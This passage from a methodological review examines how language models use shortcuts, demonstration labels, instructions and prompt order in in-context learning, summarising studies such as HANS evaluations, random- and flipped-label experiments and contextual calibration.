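| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% → 61.7% | 69.5% → 93.3% | 83.8% → 38.7% |
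| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 57.7% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 100.0% | 40.7% → 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4% → 63.9% | 53.9% → 84.4% | 96.2% → 84.7% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 40.0% → 35.6% | 75.4% → 100.0% | 41.7% → 0.0% |

LLaMA2-Chat-70B is the clearest case of demonstrations strengthening a shortcut. With demonstrations, it answered "entailment" to almost every pair with overlapping words, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the effect. It can't have answered "entailment" to everything, because the ordinary pairs have three equally common labels and it would have scored 33% on them.

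ChatGLM3-6B looks even worse on conflict cases, but its 35.6% on ordinary pairs is close to the 33% expected by chance. It may have answered "entailment" regardless of the sentences' content, which would indicate a preference for that label rather than reliance on word overlap.

A model's preference for one label can also look like resistance to a cue. Without demonstrations, Mistral-7B got 96.2% of the conflict cases right but only 53.9% of the agreement cases, so it often rejected entailment whether or not entailment was the correct answer. With three demonstrations, accuracy on conflict cases fell by 11.5 points, but average accuracy across both kinds of case rose from 75% to 85%. Anyone looking only at conflict cases would conclude that the demonstrations had made the model less accurate.

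Yuan and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompts generally do worse than prompts without examples. This holds for GPT-3.5-Turbo on HANS, but the evidence from the other models is mixed. The few-shot prompts also used only three random examples, and a different draw could have shifted the label preferences in another direction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well as giving examples raised LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy on the lexical overlap conflict cases from 3.6% to 66.2%, which suggests that the model was able to classify many of them correctly.

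GPT-4 had no trouble with lexical overlap but did with other cues. With three demonstrations, it got 71.3% of the subsequence conflict cases right. Adding phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis reduced its accuracy to 49.7%, from 83.9% on the unaltered pairs. Logically, a phrase that is always true doesn't affect the label, but a person might still answer "neutral" because they are unsure whether a text about something else entails that green is not red. Only wrong answers of "contradiction" would point to the negation shortcut. Adding a phrase without a negation, such as "and red is red", to the premise five times also reduced GPT-4's accuracy, to 69.7%, so some of the loss may come from the strangeness of the text.

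As in the experiments with planted cues, shortcut use has no simple relationship with model size. Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, and Song and colleagues draw the same conclusion from several studies in their survey. When the prompt had demonstrations, accuracy on the lexical overlap conflict cases fell across the three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat, from 75.3% for the smallest to 48.5% and then 3.6%. But the smallest model scored only 40.2% on ordinary pairs, and without demonstrations all three got between 40% and 42% of these conflict cases right. GPT-4, the most accurate model on ordinary pairs, resisted the cue best.

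### Conflict cases in the prompt

*Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) took its demonstrations from HANS itself and balanced the labels as evenly as possible. About half were therefore conflict cases, which should have shown the model that overlap isn't enough to establish entailment.

With a task description and the labels "Yes" and "No", ChatGPT's overall accuracy stayed between 72% and 76% whether it saw 4 demonstrations or as many as 64, and its accuracy was always 20 to 27 points higher on agreement cases than on conflict cases. Replacing the labels with meaningless codes such as "A4" and "B6" nearly closed this gap. With 16 demonstrations, the codes lowered accuracy on agreement cases from 84% to about 69% and raised it on conflict cases from 61% to about 69%. With four demonstrations, the codes reduced overall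 accuracy to 44.7%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the additional training that turns a language model into an assistant. They found large differences between agreement and conflict cases in models with this training, and small differences or none in comparable models without it. However, one of the models without it, LLaMA-7B, scored only 56.7% on HANS, and accuracy that close to chance leaves little room for a difference. Its counterpart with the extra training, Alpaca-7B, scored 49.6%. It tended to answer "entailment" but couldn't tell which pairs were entailments. Every HANS pair has overlapping words, so results on HANS alone can't show whether the overlap caused this tendency.

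All the models in these two studies date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models. Testing current models on HANS would also be less informative than it used to be, because HANS has been public since 2019 and its sentences or templates may be in their training data. To test whether a current model uses overlap, a tester should write new sentences.

### Odd sentences and unstable results

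Apart from its conflict cases, HANS also differs from ordinary text because its sentences are short, come from templates and sometimes use unusual constructions. A model might therefore fail on some of them because it misunderstands the grammar. That confusion alone should not push accuracy well below the 50% expected from guessing, unless the model answers "entailment" whenever it is unsure.

A better control would keep the grammar and remove the word overlap. For example, with the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer", the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors" could become "The attorney called on the physicians". If a model accepts the first version but rejects the second, the shared words caused the error. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, as Utama and colleagues did, also keeps the difficulty of the sentences constant.

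Results on challenge sets can also depend heavily on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on all of MNLI, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classifier on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, but their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the conflict cases for lexical overlap. The worst model got none of the subject-object swaps right, and the best got 66%.

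Two researchers could therefore use the same method and data and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model uses word overlap. Comparing two methods with one run each is almost useless. The variation was much smaller in the other HANS categories, so those results are less doubtful.

These 100 models trained on a full dataset. In few-shot learning, the choice of examples adds another source of variation, and researchers usually run far fewer repetitions. The weight penalty's gain of 5.4 points on HANS is small next to a spread of 50 points in one category, even as a median over five samples. The gain is more convincing because the penalty also helped on the other two challenge sets. The 31.7% that Kavumba and colleagues found after training on SNLI is less certain because they report high variance for it.

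### Testing with part of the input

Researchers have to suspect a cue before they can build a challenge set for it. A partial-input baseline can reveal that a dataset has cues without identifying them. The researcher removes a part of the input that the task requires and trains a classifier on the rest. In natural language inference, the task is to judge whether a premise supports a hypothesis, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing unless the hypothesis contains cues to the answer.

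In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, on about 550,000 SNLI pairs. The model reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with only the hypothesis, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

To find the cues behind this, he scored each pair of adjacent words *w* for each label *l*:

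score = log(number of times *w* occurs with *l*) × log(probability of *l* given *w* ÷ overall probability of *l*)

The top word pair for contradiction was "nobody is", which occurred 1,784 times, always with that label. "Is sleeping" had the label in 86% of cases. The premises are photo captions, and people who had to write a false statement about a picture apparently found it easy to write that nobody was there or that someone was asleep.

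Román Jaimes argues that accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations, so the partial-input score should be the baseline for the task. But that score only shows that a model could reach 61.6% without the premise. A model that sees both sentences may solve the same items by comparing them.

His own test suggests that the full model did use the premise. He had a language model rewrite premises so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, one rewrite moved boys on a trampoline indoors, which made "The boys are outside" false. A classifier that uses only the hypothesis must give both versions the same answer, so it can never get both right. The model trained on both premises and hypotheses got both versions right in 63.5% of cases, and further training on such pairs raised this to 81.0%. These results rule out a model that ignores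 the premise altogether, but the model may still often use shortcuts.

A partial-input baseline can also miss cues. A classifier given only the hypothesis can't detect word overlap with the premise, so a dataset could pass this test and a model could still score well on it by using the rules that HANS targets.

Román Jaimes studied fully trained classifiers. Kavumba and colleagues applied the method to few-shot learners, using partial-input classifiers to sort the test items. They counted an item as having a cue if most of these classifiers solved it, then compared the few-shot model's accuracy on items with and without cues. On SNLI, the model scored 82.2% on items with cues and 67.1% on items without them.

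This sorting has a weakness, because items that a partial-input classifier fails on may also be harder for other reasons. The MNLI results have a more serious problem, because the partial-input classifier scored 90.1%, whereas earlier work had found 53.9%. RoBERTa-large scored only 89.3% with both sentences in the experiments of Bandel and colleagues. A classifier without the premise is very unlikely to do as well as one with it, so the 90.1% may come from an error. If it does, the MNLI items "with cues" are just the easy ones.

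Their results on COPA, a test of common sense, are more informative. Each item gives an event, such as a host cancelling a party, and two possible causes or effects. Using an existing split based on a classifier that saw only the answers, Kavumba and colleagues found no sign that the few-shot model exploited cues in the answers alone when it trained on 32 examples or fewer. With more examples, a gap between the two kinds of item opened up:

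| Training examples | Items with a cue in the answers | Items without one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| 32 | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| 100 | 84.6% | 80.0% |

A small sample can keep a learner from picking up some cues, because it may not contain them. A random sample of 48 SNLI pairs has only about a 14% chance of including "nobody is". Word overlap is much harder to avoid because many entailment pairs have it.

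A second COPA split gave a different result. The researchers shuffled the words of the answers and counted an item as having a cue if most classifiers could still solve it. With 16 examples, the few-shot model scored 81.6% on items with a cue and 57.9% on the rest. But knowing that flu is a reason to cancel a party helps even when the words are shuffled, and the task is meant to test that kind of knowledge.

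### Letting a language model propose the cues

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the search for specific cues. They give a language model batches of unlabeled training examples and ask for surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. For each pattern, the language model writes a short true-or-false program that can check every example in the dataset. One such program might check whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words.

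On MNLI, this produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172. The researchers then kept the patterns that were significantly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and selected the ten highest-scoring. Most were familiar, including three versions of word overlap and several involving negation. Another linked long hypotheses to the neutral label.

An association in the data doesn't mean that a trained model uses it. To check this, a language model rewrites inputs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern's program confirms that it is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still applies. The researchers then measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. If *x* is the original input and *x*′ is the edited one, the effect on label *y* is the average of

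probability of *y* given *x*′ − probability of *y* given *x*

A pattern counts as used if the average change is below −3 percentage points and statistically significant. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Removing the broadest form of word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points, and removing negation words lowered the probability of contradiction by 8.

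These effects may be somewhat overstated. When the researchers checked 100 accepted edits, six had changed the correct label. In the worst case, where the classifier is certain before and after the edit, these label changes alone would cause a drop of 6 points, close to the smallest effects they report. They also acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else constant, and that removing several patterns together inflates the effect of each.

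The one pattern that neither model used had the strongest association with its label. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it. That is true in principle, but the example is weak. They list an average drop of 7.4 points for this pattern, well past the threshold, so the pattern apparently failed only the significance test. It occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too little data to detect its effect.

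In film reviews, the search found words such as "terrible" and "superb", but removing them had almost no effect on BERT. The researchers expected this, because such words express the sentiment itself. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so other words had to convey it. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, but it doesn't show that BERT understood the reviews in context. Someone who shares Gardner and colleagues' view of the word "amazing" would still want to test negation and sarcasm.

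UNMASK can't determine which cues are spurious, either. In a dataset of online comments labelled by people for toxicity, it found mentions of religion and ethnicity, which the label plainly shouldn't depend on. It also found insults such as "idiot", which had the largest effect, but many people would consider an insult a good reason to call a comment toxic. And because each pattern has to be a short program, the method misses cues such as topic and writing style.

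Ravuru and Srivastava verified cues only in fully trained classifiers, and their statistical filter would not work well for few-shot learning. Suppose a sample has 16 examples of each of three labels, and the search tests 172 patterns against every label. With that many tests, for a single pattern to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, it would have to appear in at least eight of the 16 examples of one label and in none of the other 32. The filter is also meant to discard patterns that occur in the sample only by chance, but a few-shot learner can pick up such patterns because it sees only its own sample.

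The editing step has no such limits, since it only requires comparing a model's answers before and after a change. A tester could ask a language model what the examples for each label have in common, skip the filter, and check each suggestion by editing new queries. This would search for cues in one particular prompt, including accidental ones that no challenge set covers.

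## Experiments that falsify the labels or instructions in the prompt

An experimenter can also edit the demonstrations and leave the queries unchanged. If demonstrations help because the model learns from them which inputs go with which labels, false labels should remove that benefit. A prompt that labels "A joy from start to finish" as negative no longer demonstrates the intended rule, but it still shows what the texts look like, which answers are possible and how to format them.

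### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran this test on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was GPT-3. They used 16 classification and ten multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six of the 26. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, with either correct or random labels. They determined each model's answers by two methods: "direct", which takes the most probable label given the input, and "channel", which takes the label that makes the input most probable.

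Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones lowered the score by 0 to 5 points for nearly every combination of model and method. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and demonstrations with random labels usually still beat no demonstrations. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the improvement from demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, but its classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

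Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from a news collection lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most cases. With the direct method, replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels. Demonstrations that listed only texts or only labels worked about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. The gains therefore seem to come mostly from the kind of text, the set of possible answers and the format. Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but did learn in the looser sense of adapting to the material and predicting better.

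There are two reasons to be cautious about the small average drops. In a two-label task, about half of random labels are correct by chance. And with the direct method, three of the models did not clearly beat guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. Results also varied by dataset, and GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news.

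### Where the labels do matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at 17 classification datasets one by one. They used GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, with 16 demonstrations and five random draws. These are some of their accuracies with the direct method:

| Task and model | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Random labels | All labels wrong |
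|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-J | 75.5% | 90.3% | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| Film reviews, GPT-NeoX | 74.5% | 88.3% | 84.9% | 70.7% |
| Financial news, GPT-NeoX | 21.9% | 80.2% | 33.6% | 25.0% |
| Entailment, GPT-NeoX | 52.7% | 57.0% | 55.9% | 54.8% |
| Hate speech, GPT-J | 89.5% | 80.5% | 64.0% | 14.0% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels that the researchers made wrong, or 31 points between all correct and all wrong. They also measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

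label effect ratio = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without demonstrations)

For GPT-NeoX on film reviews, the ratio is about a quarter, so random labels kept about three quarters of the benefit. For GPT-J on the same reviews, it is about 2.5, which is capped at 1, because random labels made the model much worse than having no examples. Testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

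The entailment row shows the problem with averages. False labels made little difference there, but correct labels had hardly helped either. Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern across their datasets, with models generally performing poorly on tasks where label correctness had little effect.

The collapse to 14.0% on the hate speech dataset probably reflects the label counts and not what the model learned about hate speech. Most posts in this dataset have the same label, so making every label wrong also changes which label dominates the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the correct labels among the demonstrations, which breaks the pairings but keeps the counts, GPT-J scored 87.7%, more than with the correct pairings. To control for the counts, the researchers repeated the test on the unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label. Accuracy still fell by 0.19 points per percentage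 point of wrong labels for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J, so correct pairings matter apart from the counts.

Contradictory evidence seems to have made GPT-J give nearly every film review the same label. Its accuracy was 49.4%, close to chance, but its F1 score, averaged over the two labels, was 33.7%. Giving every review the same label would produce an F1 score of about 33%, whereas random guessing would produce about 50%.

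### Flipped and arbitrary labels

Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt is a sharper test than randomising them. A model that ignores how the examples are labelled will keep its accuracy, while one that follows the swapped labels will give the opposite answers, so its accuracy should drop from, say, 90% to 10%.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in six tasks, with 16 demonstrations per label. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. The GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. Among Google's PaLM models, accuracy went as low as 31%, while small models generally hardly changed their answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that only large models can override what they learned in pretraining. They count even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as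 small, which would explain why Min and colleagues, who had no model more capable than GPT-3, found so little effect. The PaLM results are the best evidence that size matters, because those models differ only in size, whereas OpenAI had not published the sizes of its later models.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports a similar comparison over 100 runs with the open models LLaMA and Falcon. Flipping the labels usually significantly lowered both accuracy and the probability the models gave to the right answer. The probabilities are worth recording, since a prompt can make a model less confident without changing its answer.

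Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. The model can't learn from pretraining which word to choose, so it has to use the pairings of inputs and labels in the prompt. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On an entailment task, the two smaller PaLM models scored about as well as guessing, and only the largest, with 540 billion parameters, scored clearly higher.

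These two tests can support opposite conclusions about the same model. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with additional training on tasks phrased as instructions, never scored below chance when the labels were flipped, which suggests that it learned less from demonstrations than PaLM did. But when the labels were "foo" and "bar", it scored higher than PaLM, by 9.6 points for the smallest size. It was better at learning the pairings, but it also relied more on the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative". Not all models trained on instructions behave this way. One of them, text-davinci-002, readily followed flipped labels.

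### Recognising a task or learning one

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) name the two abilities these experiments involve. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the texts and labels, then doing it as learned in pretraining. Task learning means picking up a new link between inputs and labels from the pairings. They measured task recognition with random labels and task learning with arbitrary ones, on 16 datasets and three model families.

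Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly level as models grew and as prompts went from 8 to 32 examples. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored about 10 points above the random baseline with eight examples. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers for labels as with the real words. The rise was less steep for natural language inference than for sentiment, so a model can learn one task from a prompt but not another.

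Pan and colleagues also removed the task description from the prompts with arbitrary labels. The difference between results on those prompts and the ordinary ones therefore reflects the loss of both the label words and the description, and probably understates how well the models learn from input-label pairings alone.

However, a model can learn arbitrary labels without learning the classes themselves from the prompt. If it already recognises sentiment in reviews, it only has to find out whether "foo" means positive or negative. With six classes there are 720 ways to assign the labels, so the model needs more evidence, but it can still have learned the classes in pretraining. Pan and colleagues accept that such learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

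A better test of learning uses a rule that pretraining can't have supplied. Wei and colleagues gave models lists of 16 numbers, each labelled by whether it fell above or below a hidden linear threshold. With 32 examples, the largest Codex model, a relative of GPT-3 trained on code, scored 19 points above chance. The smaller ones scored at most 9 points above, which is hard to tell from luck with only 100 test items. So a large model of that period could learn a new rule from a prompt, though not very accurately.

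Recognition and learning may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked models through pretraining and found that the two abilities compete, and that stronger competition correlated with worse performance on prompts with demonstrations.

### Valid answers that the demonstrations didn't teach

A model whose accuracy doesn't drop when the labels are false may still be doing the task. Suppose a model classifies 90% of film reviews correctly whether the labels in the prompt are right or random. It didn't get its rule from the pairings of reviews and labels, but it may well be judging the reviewer's opinion, having learned from millions of reviews what praise looks like. If so, its accuracy is valid and would also hold on conflict cases. But it would be wrong to claim that the 16 examples in the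 prompt taught it to recognise sentiment, since they brought out an ability it already had.

The difference matters for tasks that pretraining didn't cover. Suppose a company sorts its letters by an internal rule that appears nowhere on the internet. A model that relies on recognising tasks from pretraining will fail or perform a similar, familiar task instead. Min and colleagues warn that prompting may not work for such tasks, and suggest fine-tuning on labelled data as one alternative.

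Stable performance under random labels also doesn't prove that the model uses the intended feature. The model may have learned a shortcut in pretraining, such as accepting a hypothesis because it repeats the premise's words, and random labels won't disrupt that shortcut either.

Sensitivity to the labels is just as ambiguous. If all the positive reviews in a prompt end in an exclamation mark, a model that learns "exclamation mark means positive" depends on correct labels as much as one that learns to recognize opinions. A model that learns more from the pairings of reviews and labels can also learn more from a cue in them. Song and colleagues apply this reasoning to the results of Pan and colleagues to explain why larger models might be more prone to shortcuts in demonstrations. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that larger models are more prone to them is weak.

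### False instructions

If a model uses an instruction to work out what to do, a misleading instruction should hurt its performance. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested this by training several models on natural language inference with more than 30 hand-written templates and 13 sets of answer words. In the few-shot setting, the models often learned just as fast with irrelevant or misleading templates as with good ones. The answer words mattered more than the meaning of the prompt as a whole.

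This is good evidence that a prompt can work for reasons other than its meaning. It is weaker evidence that the models couldn't understand instructions, because the training examples already showed which answers were right. A model could learn the task from those examples and ignore the template, even if it understood the template.

Without training examples, a model has to rely more on the instruction. Webson and Pavlick describe the evidence for instruction-tuned models in this setting as mixed. In the later experiment with underspecified demonstrations, naming the intended feature helped the instruction-tuned model on average, so the wording of an instruction can matter when the examples leave the task ambiguous.

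### Worked solutions that mislead reasoning models

Even correct demonstrations can hurt the performance of more recent models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each question, they added the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 to the prompt, along with their full solutions.

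Accuracy fell for all five models on both AIME and GPQA when the prompt included worked examples. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, the drop was 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three. The DeepSeek models had been trained on solutions in the same style as the examples, so an unfamiliar style is an unlikely cause.

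The researchers attribute part of this to copying. When a worked problem shares its wording with the question, the model treats the two as the same and reuses steps that don't apply. In one case, the demonstration formed two numbers as close together as possible from the digits 1 to 8, by splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The question was to find eight-digit numbers that use each of those digits once and are divisible by 22. The model's solution required the digits in odd positions and those in even positions to each add up to 18.

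That conclusion is correct. A number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums differ by a multiple of 11. Here the sums total 36, so their difference is even, and since it can't exceed 16, it must be zero. The model may have borrowed the step without justifying it, but the step wasn't the mistake.

In a more convincing case, the question was about choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has both neighbours chosen, which forbids three chosen chairs in a row but allows two. The demonstration ruled out certain neighbouring pairs, and the model applied the stricter rule that no two chosen chairs may be adjacent. Wang and colleagues class this as a failure to transfer the demonstration's strategy, though it also looks like a shortcut based on surface resemblance.

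In one experiment, the model reasoned with the demonstration in view, but the demonstration was removed before the final answer. Accuracy was higher than when the demonstration stayed in, but lower than with no demonstration at all. This suggests that the demonstration interferes with both the reasoning and the answer. Comparing similar worked problems with unrelated ones of the same length would separate the effect of copying from that of a much longer prompt. However, models did better than with no demonstration when they first compared the demonstrated problem with the new one, extracted a general strategy, and then solved the new problem without seeing the worked solution.

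The percentages from the label experiments with GPT-3, PaLM and their contemporaries don't apply to the models of 2026. A model that now classifies film reviews almost perfectly without examples will score the same with correct and random labels because it doesn't need the examples. But the effect of the labels still seems to depend on the task. In the 2026 experiment on countries and sports, the Qwen3 models did far better with examples that identified the rule than with ambiguous ones, so the pairing of inputs with labels still matters when the model has to work out from the prompt which rule to use.

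### A test with four sets of labels

Anyone with a two-label task can run a small version of these experiments. Take 16 demonstrations, eight for each label, and prepare four versions of the prompt with the same texts in the same order:

- **Correct:** leave the labels as they are.
- **Random:** swap the labels of four examples from each class. Exactly half the labels are then right, and each label still appears eight times. Independent coin flips would leave at least 12 of the 16 labels correct in about one prompt in 26.
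- **Flipped:** swap all the labels.
- **Arbitrary:** use two neutral words, and reverse their meanings in half of the prompts. Pan and colleagues found that even "0" leans towards "negative".

The rest of the prompt should be the same in every version and shouldn't name the task, because an instruction to judge sentiment would make no sense with the labels "foo" and "bar". The first three versions should be scored against the true labels, and the last against the meanings of the neutral words in that prompt. The test items should include agreement and conflict cases for any cue the demonstrations might contain. With 200 of each, the standard error of each accuracy is at most about 3.5 percentage points. Repeating the test with several draws of demonstrations shows how much the results depend on the particular examples, and a run without demonstrations shows how much room there was to improve.

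For a model that can apply its rule with 90% accuracy, and a test with equally common labels, the explanations predict these results:

| What the model does | Correct | Random | Flipped | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the task and ignores the pairings | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Learns the intended rule from the pairings | 90% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Gives one label whatever the input | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
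| Learns a cue from the pairings, agreement cases | 90% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Learns a cue from the pairings, conflict cases | 10% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

Real models' results will usually fall between the rows. A model that uses both its pretraining and the prompt might score 90% with correct labels, 80% with random ones and 50% with flipped ones. A model that stays accurate with flipped labels may also be treating them as the user's mistakes, so arbitrary labels are a fairer test of whether it can learn from how inputs and labels are paired.

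A model that has learned the intended rule and one that has learned a cue answer identically unless the test includes conflict cases, where the rule and the cue give different answers. On these cases, comparing correct with random labels is especially useful, because random labels break the link between the cue and the answer in the prompt. If accuracy on them rises from 60% to 85% when the labels become random, the model was learning the cue from the correctly labelled demonstrations. If accuracy is far below 50% with correct, random and flipped labels alike, the model learned the shortcut in pretraining, and relabelling the demonstrations won't remove it.

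## Predictions that follow the order, format or label words of the prompt

Something in the prompt or in pretraining can push a model towards one answer regardless of the input. For example, a model may label nearly every film review "positive" without using the reviewer's opinion (a valid feature) or the punctuation (a shortcut). This bias can lower accuracy as much as a shortcut does, and on some test sets the two are indistinguishable.

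### What pushes a model towards one answer

The clearest sign that a model is following superficial features of the prompt is that it gives nearly every input the same label. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model a labelled negative review followed by a labelled positive one, and it classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly. When they reversed the order, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about what a model would get by giving every review the same label.

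Zhao and colleagues found three biases behind such results. The first is towards the label that appears most often in the prompt, so a prompt with more positive than negative reviews usually pushes the model towards "positive". A single demonstration is enough to cause this bias, because its label is the only one in the prompt. On DBPedia, which has descriptions of things from 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, and the model often repeated the demonstration's label.

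The model also favours the last label shown, and this effect can outweigh that of the most common label. After three positive reviews and a final negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

Models also predict label words more often when those words are common in ordinary text. The 14 DBPedia topics are equally frequent, but GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often GPT-3 chose a label word correlated with the word's frequency on the web (r = 0.67).

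Topic words in the input can have a similar effect. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J strings of random English words to label as "hate" or "neutral", and its predictions favored neither label. When they drew the random words from a collection of tweets for hate speech detection, the model gave "hate" a probability of 95%, although the strings made no sense and the two labels are almost equally common in the collection. In the same way, a model might call most patients sick because medical notes contain many words associated with illness.

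On three tweet datasets where this effect was strong, larger GPT-3 models did no better than smaller ones. Adding demonstrations didn't help either. GPT-J's average F1 score was 56.0 with no demonstrations and 53.7 with 16.

### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which measures the model's bias toward particular labels and corrects for it. The user keeps the prompt and its demonstrations but replaces the review with a content-free text, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. For each real review, the user divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free text, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

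Suppose the content-free text gets 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and a test review gets 0.6 and 0.4:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free text | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Test review | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Test review ÷ content-free text | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The answer changes from positive to negative. The model gave "positive" a probability above 50%, but it gives "positive" an even higher probability when there is no review, so the review counts as evidence for "negative".

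With two labels, this is the same as moving the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 70%. A misplaced cut-off can greatly reduce accuracy. For one sentiment prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 would have been 94% accurate with a cut-off of 68%. It had ranked the reviews in nearly the right order from negative to positive, so its errors came mainly from the cut-off.

Calibration often helped considerably. With four demonstrations, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. With eight demonstrations, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%. The largest model already scored 95.6% on those reviews, and calibration lowered its score to 95.3%.

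### When calibration makes a problem or hides one

The method depends on the content-free text being neutral, and "N/A" isn't always neutral. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" pushed the model towards "positive" on sentiment tasks, presumably because "N/A" looks slightly negative as a review. Calibrating with random English words didn't have this effect.

Neither kind of text reveals a bias that comes from the dataset's topic. On the three tweet datasets, calibration lowered GPT-J's zero-shot F1 score from 56.0 to 30.9. Fei and colleagues therefore built their content-free texts from the dataset's own words. They drew as many random words as an average tweet contains, recorded the label probabilities, and repeated this 20 times. They then divided the model's label probabilities for each tweet by the averages, which raised the score to 65.9. The estimate can still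 be wrong, and the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that both methods have trouble estimating the bias in tasks that involve more than one sentence.

Calibration also treats every lean toward a label as an error, but the lean may be justified if that label is more common. Suppose that 90% of the comments on a website are harmless, and a model gives a content-free comment a 0.9 probability of being harmless. It gives a real comment probabilities of 0.8 for "harmless" and 0.2 for "hateful". Calibration changes these to 0.31 and 0.69, so the model now labels the comment hateful. If the original probabilities were accurate, that label will be wrong for four in five such comments.

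To see what calibration can hide, it helps to write the model's answer to a review as a sum. In a simplified picture,

log-odds of "positive" = effect of the opinion + effect of a cue in the review + skew

The first two terms vary from review to review, while the skew is the same for all reviews that follow the same prompt. Calibration subtracts only an estimate of the skew, so if the model also rates reviews with an exclamation mark higher, that difference remains. The model can still look sound because its predictions are now evenly split. Someone who compares only the scores before and after calibration may also conclude that the model has learned more from its demonstrations, when only the cut-off has moved.

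With two labels, calibration never changes which of two reviews gets the higher probability of "positive". A tester can therefore measure how often a randomly chosen positive review gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. If that happens 95% of the time but accuracy is near 50%, the model can do the task but its predictions are skewed toward one label. If it happens half the time, the model can't distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, and calibration won't help.

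### The order of the demonstrations

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of the same four film reviews, used as demonstrations, on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy, while others did little better than guessing. For most of the failed prompts, the model predicted one label far more often than the other.

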